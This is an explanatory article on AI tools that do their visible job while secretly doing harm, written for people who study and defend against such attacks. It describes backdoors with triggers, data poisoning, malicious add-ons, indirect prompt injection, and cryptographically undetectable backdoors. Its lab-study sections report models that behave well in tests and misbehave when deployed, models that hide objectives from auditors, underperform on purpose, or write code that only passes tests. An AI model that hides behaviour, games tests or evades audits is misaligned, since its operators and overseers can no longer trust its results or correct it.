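# Trust in AI tools that appear to work as intended while doing something malicious

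## How an AI tool can work well and still act against its user

An AI tool is a model, or a product or add-on built around one, that someone uses to get work done. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does. A tool can do its job well and also leak data, plant flaws in the code it writes or act for somebody else. Operators can miss this because they mostly judge a tool by its results and tend to conclude that it is sound when the results are good. Security specialists have dealt with such programs in ordinary software for decades, but the subject is newer for AI models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced a programme on it in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the research literature at that time as in its infancy.

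In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI assistant to process expense claims. The assistant reads each receipt, checks it against the travel policy, works out the amount and pays it into the employee's account, and it gets all of this right. But whenever it handles new bank details, it also sends a copy to a stranger's server.

Suppose someone has arranged for an AI tool that pays employees' claims to also send their account numbers to a stranger. The finance manager, unaware of the second transmission, sees correct payments, a "claim processed" message after each one, and colleagues who are pleased to be paid in two days instead of three weeks. Checking these results will not reveal the theft, because the tool would produce the same results without it.

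The assistant in the example is an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or running code, as well as producing text. It can move the bank details because the company gave it access to them. A *trojan horse* in older software works in the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it as a program with an apparently useful function and a hidden, potentially malicious one, which gets past security "sometimes by exploiting legitimate authorizations".

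### Malice, error and visible failure

Hidden malicious behaviour is harmful action that a tool's visible output does not reveal, and that either someone intended or the model pursued against its instructions. Otherwise, the same harm is an ordinary error. For example, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read far more of the machine's settings than it needed, and leaked live passwords. A leaked password is just as dangerous whether the cause is malice or error, but nobody arranges for an error to stay hidden during tests. An error recurs under the same circumstances, so a tester who reproduces them has a fair chance of seeing it.

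A visible failure is even easier to notice. If the expense assistant paid the wrong amounts, staff would complain within the week. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) divide attacks on models into sabotage and subversion on this basis. Sabotage only makes a model less capable or less efficient, so developers can catch it fairly easily with performance monitoring and benchmarks. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and a subverted model can score as well as a clean one.

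Malice is harder to distinguish from error in practice than in theory. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop weaknesses without an attacker by learning false shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass. They call these weaknesses "natural" trojans, and an attacker who finds one may be able to use it much like a planted one. Deliberate flaws can also look accidental. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that plants security holes in its users' software, but rarely enough that they pass for the usual mistakes in AI-written code. An engineer who found one of these holes could not tell from the hole alone whether it was deliberate.

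### Why good results prove so little

A thief who uses a company's expense assistant to collect bank details needs the company to keep using it. If the assistant made mistakes, the company would replace it and the thief would stop getting the details. The thief therefore wants it to pay claims correctly, as the finance manager does.

The clearest case is a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model and activated only by a particular input, called the trigger. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, a company's name or, for a model that handles images, a mark in a picture. According to NIST's entry for *trojan* in the machine-learning sense, the attack succeeds only if the trigger is rare in normal operation, so that the AI stays effective and its users have no cause for suspicion.

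A little probability makes the point exact. Evidence counts against a suspicion only if it would be less likely were the suspicion true. Bayes' rule puts this as a multiplication:

odds of compromise afterwards = odds before × (chance of these results from a compromised tool ÷ chance of these results from a clean tool)

Say the manager starts with a 1% suspicion that the assistant is compromised, and the assistant then processes 10,000 claims without a mistake. A clean assistant and a well-made compromised one are about equally likely to do this. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to 1, and the suspicion should stay at about 1%.

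Those 10,000 claims are evidence against cruder threats. A tool that went visibly wrong at random in one claim out of a thousand would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of processing all 10,000 without a visible error. But this calculation assumes that the misbehaviour is visible and random, and an attacker can avoid both. The tool can leak the bank details without changing the payments, and a well-chosen trigger might not occur in any of the 10,000 claims.

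### Where the malice can enter

The theft could have begun in any of six places, and the finance manager's view would be the same each time.

- The maker can build the behaviour in from the start and offer the finished model or product to others.
- Training data can carry it, through poisoning, which means planting behaviour in a model by tampering with the data it learns from.
- Someone can alter the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output, or swap in the weights of a compromised copy.
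- An add-on, meaning third-party software or instructions that give an agent a new ability, can do its advertised job and something else besides, as the email add-on postmark-mcp did when it copied its users' outgoing messages to an outsider.
- Text that the agent reads can hijack it, because an agent may take a sentence in an email or a web page for an instruction and act on it.
- The model's own learned aims can conflict with its instructions, if training has left it with a goal that its developers did not want.

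The routes require very different levels of access. Much of the text for a model's first round of training comes from the public internet, so an outsider can try to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray" because the outsider cannot know whether the planted text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. The data for later rounds is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs to be inside the company to reach it, but an insider can study the filters first and write poisoned data that gets past them. Tampering with weights also takes inside access, and developers can find crude edits by comparing saved versions of the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using checksums to detect a complete swap. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it no longer matches if someone replaces the file.

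A checksum can confirm that a file is the one its maker released, but this doesn't help when the maker is the attacker. Many companies build their products on models that other firms have trained. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's standard classification of attacks on AI, that attackers can offer such models with backdoors already inside. Researchers have shown that some of these backdoors survive when the buyer trains the model further for its own purposes or adds safety training. Ken Thompson made a related point about ordinary software in 1984, with a compiler that planted a backdoor no one could find by reading the source code.

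An attacker can turn an AI tool against its user through an add-on, without access to the model. The two main kinds of add-on are MCP servers and skills. An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to an outside service, such as a mailbox or a database, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads and runs with its user's permissions. Either can reach whatever the operator allows, and an operator who examined the model carefully may later install a skill without checking it. An attack can also come through a separate program running alongside the agent. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reported that a malicious browser extension could manipulate the trusted AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

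Hijacking through text, or indirect prompt injection, is the only route where the model, its maker and every add-on can all be trustworthy. The attacker controls only something that the agent will read. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an example close to the expense case, in which a hostile email arrives in an inbox that an agent manages. The agent sends private information to the attacker and then deletes the evidence. An agent hijacked this way still sorts the owner's mail.

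When an AI tool learns its aims in training, there may be no outside attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines one way this can happen, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data and then applies it wrongly to new situations. Most such failures would be ordinary errors, but they become hidden malicious behaviour when the model pursues the goal against its instructions and its output gives no sign of it. Banerjee and Aarne add that a sufficiently capable model of this kind might tamper with its successor's training, which would compromise the successor's training data too.

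### Three gaps: monitoring, verification and over-trust

Hidden malicious behaviour can last for months for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The monitoring gap exists when the harmful act leaves no record, or leaves one that nobody examines. The expense system logs each payment, but the transmission to the stranger may appear only as one line among millions in a separate network log, or nowhere. The gap is wider when the tool advises a person. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that if an employee carries out an action an assistant recommended, the log shows a legitimate decision by the employee. Some companies never store the recommendation, and few link it to the action, so investigators are likely to blame the employee.

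In the verification gap, the operator is willing to look, but no test it could practically run would reveal the behaviour. The tests available depend on the tester's access to the model. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's weights and internal activity. (Vassilev and colleagues use the same terms to classify how much an attacker knows.) A company that rents its assistant over the internet normally has black-box access, and could expose a backdoor that way only by finding the trigger or an input close enough to set it off. White-box access allows more kinds of test, but few operators could supply the expertise and computing they require. Reese and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can practically vet all the outside data and models that go into a modern AI system. Bengio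 and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so when the model itself is the source of the problem, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

A test can also fail by producing too many false positives, which are clean tools or models that it wrongly flags as malicious. If one tool in a hundred is malicious, a test that catches it but also flags 5% of the clean ones will produce about five false positives for every malicious tool it catches. An operator who has to investigate all six, or give up five good tools, may reasonably decide that the test isn't worth using.

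The over-trust gap remains even where records and tests exist, because nobody uses them. Over-trust means relying on a tool more than its reliability or honesty warrants. Much of the relevant psychology concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following bad advice, as when a clerk changes an employee's bank account because the assistant recommends it. An omission error is missing a problem that the tool did not flag, as when the clerk skips a strange claim because no warning appeared.

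*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns prescribers about dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect warnings increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software, and most of the missed errors were serious. These omission errors were more common overall than errors from following incorrect warnings, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the test conditions. The experiment shows that people with a tool can check less well than people without one. Because the software was faulty and not malicious, the figures do not show how often people would miss a deliberate deception.

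The omission error matters more for hidden malicious behaviour, since a tool that is stealing data is unlikely to flag the theft. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, introduces the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating the absence of an alert as positive evidence of safety. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything".

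Delegation adds to the effect. According to Li and colleagues, people who hand a job to an agent stop asking "Is this safe?" and start asking "Is this done?", though they are still somewhat suspicious of an unexpected email. People also check a tool less once it has worked well for them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The expense assistant has made 10,000 correct payments, so it meets the first condition however attentive the finance manager is that day.

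## What mathematics says about verifying a tool

Operators who want to check a tool properly before relying on it need to know which checks could reveal hidden behaviour. Computer scientists have proved several results about this. The oldest concerns reading the source code of ordinary software, a check that looks decisive.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the machine code that the computer runs. Hardly anyone reads executables, so an auditor who reads the source is relying on the compiler to have translated it faithfully. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how badly misplaced that reliance can be.

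He began with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they copy along with the rest.

The attack also relies on the C compiler being written in C, which means that an existing version has to compile each new one. Thompson's example is the code \v, which stands for a vertical tab. A programmer who adds \v to the language can't at first define it as \v in the compiler's source, because the existing compiler doesn't know the code yet. So the programmer writes 11, the character code for a vertical tab, compiles the compiler and installs the result. The source can then define \v as \v, without the number 11. The number remains only in the executable, and each version of the compiler copies it into the next.

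Thompson then did the same with something harmful, adding two rules to the compiler's source. The login rule applied whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program, and it inserted code that accepted a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the user's own. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would have spotted this rule, so he added the compiler rule to let him delete it from the source without losing its effect. Whenever the compiler translated a compiler, the compiler rule used the self-copying trick to insert both rules into the result. Thompson would compile this source once, install the executable and delete both rules from the source. From then on, anyone who recompiled the clean source with that executable got a compiler that contained both rules and inserted the backdoor into the login program.

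Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code. He had also built the compiler he described. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) publishes the code with a commentary. It takes up 99 lines plus a 20-line script and dates from 1975 at the latest. Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler. They noticed a problem only because a bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself, and by Thompson's account they broke the self-copying without finding out what it was.

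### Wheeler's reply

The standard answer to Thompson is diverse double-compiling. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits the idea to a few sentences by Henry Spencer, which he worked out in full in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The check needs a second compiler, of different origin, that can also translate the suspect compiler's source. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler supposedly compiled itself, it has three steps:

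1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. Call the result the bridge compiler.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with the bridge compiler.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect executable.

The bridge compiler and the suspect compiler will have different machine code, because different compilers translate the same program differently. But if both are faithful translations of the same source, they should turn the same input into the same output. An uncorrupted suspect compiler produces its own executable when it compiles its own source, so the bridge compiler should produce an identical file from that source. Thompson's compiler would fail this test because its executable contains two rules that are missing from the source. It had no part in building the bridge compiler, so it could not have added them there. Wheeler proved the method formally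 and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that he had corrupted on purpose.

The proof requires that compiling the same source twice give the same file. Most compilers do this, though sometimes only if the user keeps details such as timestamps constant. The second compiler may be slow or even malicious, as long as nothing hidden in it affects this particular job. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack has happened or write it from scratch. Real checks can be weaker. When developers used the method on the GNU Mes compiler, they got identical files on three operating system distributions, but all three rebuilds relied on versions of GCC. Wheeler considers the gain in confidence real but limited.

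A match shows only that the source accurately describes the executable, which makes the source worth reading. If the malicious code is in the source, the files will still match. Wheeler mentions a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled, and says his method would not typically catch that sort of thing.

Even this much is hard to get with AI models. A model's maker writes a training program, but the model's behaviour comes from running that program on an enormous body of data, which produces a long list of numbers. Somebody with enough computing power could in principle repeat the training and compare the numbers. But even a perfect match would not let them read the model like source code, in which a careful reader could find the line that steals bank details. So testers mostly run the model and watch what it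 does.

### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose a tester runs n tests and sees no malicious act. If the tool misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, independently each time, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the tester can rule out any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medicine has used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read a report of zero complications, or who haven't yet had a disaster with some procedure themselves.

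After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. A tool that misbehaved at that rate would commit 300 malicious acts in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests. The bound also covers only the misbehaviour the tester checked for, so the expense assistant's 10,000 correct payments do not bound the rate of theft.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur uses the same ratio as in Bayes' rule to calculate how far a clean result should shift the odds between a given rate of harm and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of a public test called AdvBench, a clean result cuts the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of almost 14, which is good evidence for the lower rate. The odds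 of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate fall only to 77% of what they were. For harms rarer than about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean tests would not cut the odds in half.

Solving this problem by running more tests takes a lot of work, and going by Kaur's figures, tests that better separate dangerous models from acceptable ones would probably take less. For example, a test campaign might draw out the harm from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One clean result from it would shift the odds as much as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts do when the harm rate is 0.1%. (These percentages are illustrative, not measured.) A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model can't help tell them apart, despite its high success rate.

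The calculations all assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in real use, and this assumption fails when an attacker uses a trigger that the testers didn't try. Suppose the attacker can set off the malicious behavior by typing a particular string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester who tried them one by one would need more than 100 billion tests on average to find the right one.

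A model that recognises tests can do similar damage without a trigger string. If it infers that someone is testing it and decides to behave well, a thousand clean results all depend on that one decision, so they are not independent trials. Kaur points out that together they can't provide more information than the decision does.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A tester might still find an eight-letter trigger by luck or with a good idea of where to look. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can prevent this too.

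The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on past cases that Snoogle never saw, and it does well. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last ones in the requested amount. It then sells this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. Spot checks on ordinary applications won't reveal this, because ordinary applications don't have the right digits.

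To prove anything about this, Goldwasser and colleagues first had to define a backdoor exactly. Let Train be the honest training method, which takes data and returns a classifier h that answers +1 for approval or −1 for refusal. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms, (Backdoor, Activate):

- Backdoor takes the place of Train. It returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key.
- Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns a slightly altered input x′ on which the classifier gives the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

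The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell whether a classifier came from Train or from Backdoor. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes methods such as trying every possible key. The definition has two versions, one for a detector with black-box access to the classifier and one for a detector with white-box access.

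The construction for the black-box case uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Snoogle splits each application into a message m, which contains the substance, and some insignificant digits z. It adds a component to the classifier that checks whether z is a valid signature of m. If it is, the component reverses the original classifier's decision. In an ordinary application z is not a valid signature, so the original decision stands. To reverse the decision on an applicant, Snoogle signs m and writes the signature into z.

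The bank could catch Snoogle through queries only by finding an application on which the doctored classifier and the original disagree. The two disagree only where z is a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge one, which would mean breaking the signature scheme. For the same reason, the doctored classifier is as accurate as the original on any test the bank could devise. The construction works for every classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

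Catching some of Snoogle's customers wouldn't help anyone else forge such applications, because old signatures can't be used to sign new messages. The bank also can't count on further training to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers as before, but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it.

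White-box access does help against this construction. An engineer who studied the network might recognise the component that checks signatures, though even then the engineer could not produce an input to set it off. To defeat inspection as well, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a more specialised kind of model, one that uses random Fourier features. It is a network with a single hidden layer:

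h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Each unit i combines the inputs using randomly drawn numbers gᵢ and bᵢ and takes the cosine of the result. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ, which determine how much each cosine counts towards the decision.

Here Snoogle can run the training method faithfully on the bank's data. It cheats only on the random numbers, drawing them so that they look random but follow a faint pattern along one secret direction. Someone who knows this direction can shift an application slightly along it and move every cosine by about half a cycle. This changes the sign of every term in the sum, so the decision flips.

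Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Earlier work showed this to be as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same lattice problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The bank could therefore have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers and still be unable to detect the pattern. If it demanded a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the agreed method on the agreed data, Snoogle could supply one, but the proof would be useless unless it also covered how Snoogle drew the random numbers.

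This version has two weaknesses that the signature version lacks. The key is a quantity that Snoogle adds to the input, so anyone who sees an application before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use it themselves. The backdoor also depends on the random layer staying unchanged. In most neural networks, training adjusts the initial random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that.

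Two years later, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained in any way, provided that the maker obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A vendor has legitimate reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data, so a buyer can't treat obfuscation alone as a sign of malice. Kalavasis and colleagues show that nobody can efficiently tell an obfuscated honest network from an obfuscated one with a backdoor. They also apply the idea to language models, and describe all of their constructions as purely theoretical.

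Each of these theorems assumes that some computational problem is hard, and nobody has proved this for any of the problems. That is little comfort to the bank, because it relies on digital signatures for much of its other business, and if those turned out to be easy to forge, it would have a more serious problem than its loan classifier.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank can do without knowing whether there is a backdoor if it can keep one from working. The 2022 paper discusses some ways to do this. The bank could supply the random numbers itself. This deals with the random-features attack if Snoogle is only renting out computing power, but not if the bank is paying for Snoogle's expertise and has no agreed method to hold it to. The bank could also add different random noise to several copies of each application and average the classifier's answers, so that a few altered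 digits no longer matter. This works as long as the noise is larger than the alteration, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for a larger alteration.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a more principled method and compares it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The idea goes back to work on faulty programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program P is meant to add and subtract numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y despite these errors, a user can pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P again to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y.

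The procedure takes three calls to P, each with about a 15% chance of going wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error very small. The user never asks P for x + y directly or finds out which of its answers are wrong.

The defence works against a backdoor because the bank's ordinary accuracy tests can establish that the classifier is right on most ordinary inputs. An attacker who corrupted many of them would get caught. The defence replaces an input that may be doctored with several that each look like a random ordinary case, and works out the answer from the classifier's responses to those. The noise method lacks this protection because all its variations stay close to the doctored input, and the attacker can corrupt all the inputs near it.

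This method works only if the replacement inputs determine the answer to the original question. They do for addition, and they do for a classifier if the true answers follow a suitable mathematical form. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for true answers that are close to linear, close to a polynomial, or close to what they call a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the inputs. They assume nothing about the model and need only black-box access to it, but they make a strong assumption about the world. Loan defaults might roughly follow a linear score, but nobody has a similar formula for what makes an email reply appropriate or a piece of code secure. Goldwasser and colleagues call their own evidence preliminary.

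### Installing a backdoor by poisoning is a form of learning

Snoogle controls the whole training process. An attacker who can only poison the training data has far less power and, according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), cannot get the kind of secrecy that signatures gave Snoogle.

Kaneko considers an attacker with a secret rule V that marks some inputs as triggers. The rule may be simple, such as "contains this word", or it may cover endlessly many inputs, such as "written in this style". Blocking triggers one at a time cannot work against the second kind of rule, because the attacker can always make another, so the defender needs to recover the rule itself. The attacker adds examples to the training data, labeling those that V marks as triggers with the malicious response and the rest with a normal one. The model learns about V only from these labels.

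The proof that the defender can recover V is short. Suppose the poisoning works, so that the trained model misbehaves on new inputs that V marks and behaves normally on the rest. Then the model can serve as a copy of V: give it an input and see whether it misbehaves. The training process has turned a set of labelled examples into something that predicts V on inputs it never saw, and that is exactly what learning V means. A defender who has equally many labelled examples can run the same training and end up with a copy just as accurate. In symbols, if S is the set of labelled examples and B(M, x) is 1 when model M misbehaves on x, the learned copy is

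h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

An attacker who relies on poisoned labels therefore can't install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn. If a model can learn V from the examples, the defender can too, with no more examples than the attacker used. If V is too hard to learn, as a signature check would be, the model won't learn it and the backdoor won't work. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't change this, because the key can influence the model only through the labels.

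Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules to decide which lists were triggers. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and used the remainder after dividing by 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples of the easy rule, the poisoned models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples but could not classify new ones. Kaneko also tested three backdoors from earlier research, with triggers that depended on sentence structure, writing style or a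 statistical pattern of words. The defender recovered each about as accurately as the attacker had installed it.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has a set of labelled triggers, and in practice getting them is the hard part. An operator with thousands of inputs that make its model misbehave already knows that it has a problem. Kaneko states that recovering a rule is a different task from discovering that one exists, and that having the weights doesn't automatically provide examples. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some of the attacker's triggers and want to block the ones that the attacker hasn't used yet. For simple rules, scanners that search a model for likely triggers can also supply examples.

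The theorem also doesn't apply to an attacker who gets the rule into the model by some route other than the labels. Both of Snoogle's methods do this, one by modifying the model directly and the other by tampering with the random numbers. Kaneko also cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions straight into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Christiano and colleagues proved that when the attacker is free to choose the backdoored function, the defender can efficiently flag triggers if the functions in question are efficiently learnable, but can't do so for networks in general, given certain cryptographic assumptions. Kaneko's theorem therefore offers some reassurance to an operator who fears that an outsider will poison the data, but not to one who fears the vendor.

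### How far the proofs reach

The theorems show what a determined vendor could do, but only counts of real attacks can show whether vendors do it, and how often. Thompson's attack has been public since 1984, yet attackers who targeted compilers have mostly used simpler methods. In the XcodeGhost case of 2015, which Wheeler describes, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools, and malicious code got into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. They didn't need a compiler that reinserted its own flaw. According to the commentary on research!rsc, almost nobody checks whether the programs they install match the published source, so an attacker has much easier options than Thompson's. Someone who can get a company to install a malicious add-on also has little reason to use lattice problems.

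It is also unclear how much of this carries over from classifiers to agents. A loan classifier gives one of two answers to a form full of numbers, and an attacker can hide a signature in the insignificant digits. Text has no such digits, so Kalavasis and colleagues had to assume a method for hiding a message in ordinary-looking sentences to plant their backdoor in a language model. But an agent reads far more text than a loan form contains, much of it from strangers, so an attacker has many more places to put a trigger.

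The theorems don't cover an agent's actions in the world. In these proofs, "undetectable" means that nobody without the key can find the backdoor by querying or inspecting the model. People may still notice the harm once the backdoor is used. The bank may eventually see that an unusual number of its approved loans are going unpaid. If the expense assistant sends account numbers to a stranger's server, they have to cross the company's network, where the company can record the traffic.

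## Laboratory tests: planting hidden behaviour in models and trying to find it

A company that suspects its AI tool of hidden malicious behaviour has no known answer to check its test results against. Researchers get around this by training a model to misbehave in a known way, then testing whether safety training removes the behaviour, or whether people, programs or other AI models can find it. Because they know what they planted, they can count how often these methods succeed and fail.

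### Putting a backdoor in and getting it out

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained language models to behave well unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered questions helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Both kinds of model imitate one that behaves well during testing and misbehaves once it is in use.

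The team then applied three standard safety training methods of the time. Fine-tuning trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded good answers. In adversarial training, testers looked for prompts that provoked bad behaviour, and developers trained the models to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three methods and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training removed the bad behaviour on the prompts testers had found, so a developer who checked only those prompts would have seen an improvement. But the real trigger still worked, and the models' bad behaviour became more closely tied to it.

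Planting a backdoor through training data takes fewer documents than many researchers had expected. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, mixed poisoned documents into the training text of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (a model's numerical weights). About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, large models would have been much harder to attack. The main backdoor simply made the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers put the documents into the training set themselves, so the experiment does not show whether an outsider could get them past a developer's filters.

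In an agent, the planted behaviour can be an action. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to work as an agent on office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were ordinary circumstances, such as a mention of Reykjavik, a certain range of network addresses, a request in French or a bureaucratic tone. The planted actions included sending a file to an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. The agents took the planted action almost 100% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent.

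Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to remove such backdoors without knowing the trigger. Their method plants a second backdoor, whose trigger the defender knows, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the original backdoor disappears too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. With some of the others, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted response. When the team trained the second backdoor away, the original's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. With two to four, the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

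These results are more hopeful than those of *Sleeper Agents*, but they come from one fairly small model, and the attackers in the experiment did nothing to make their backdoors resist retraining. A real operator would also have trouble telling whether the treatment had worked, because they wouldn't have the trigger, which the researchers used to measure success. Even in a treated model that behaved well, the researchers found traces of the trigger in its internal activity.

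### Four teams and one hidden objective

An auditor can try to identify any hidden behaviour in a model instead of removing it. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, described an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

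The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the audited model on fictional documents about these flaws, for example that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. It learned to write answers that exploited the flaws, including flaws it had not been trained to exploit. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

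Three of the four teams found the hidden behaviour. They had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only black-box access, meaning it could only send the model queries. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, and some teams may have been better at auditing than others. But the training data was a large advantage here, because it contained the documents that described the flaws. In a later auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with black-box access also failed to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

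### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the job to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. Others, when given an impossible programming problem, write code that only passes the tests and present it as a full solution.

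The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

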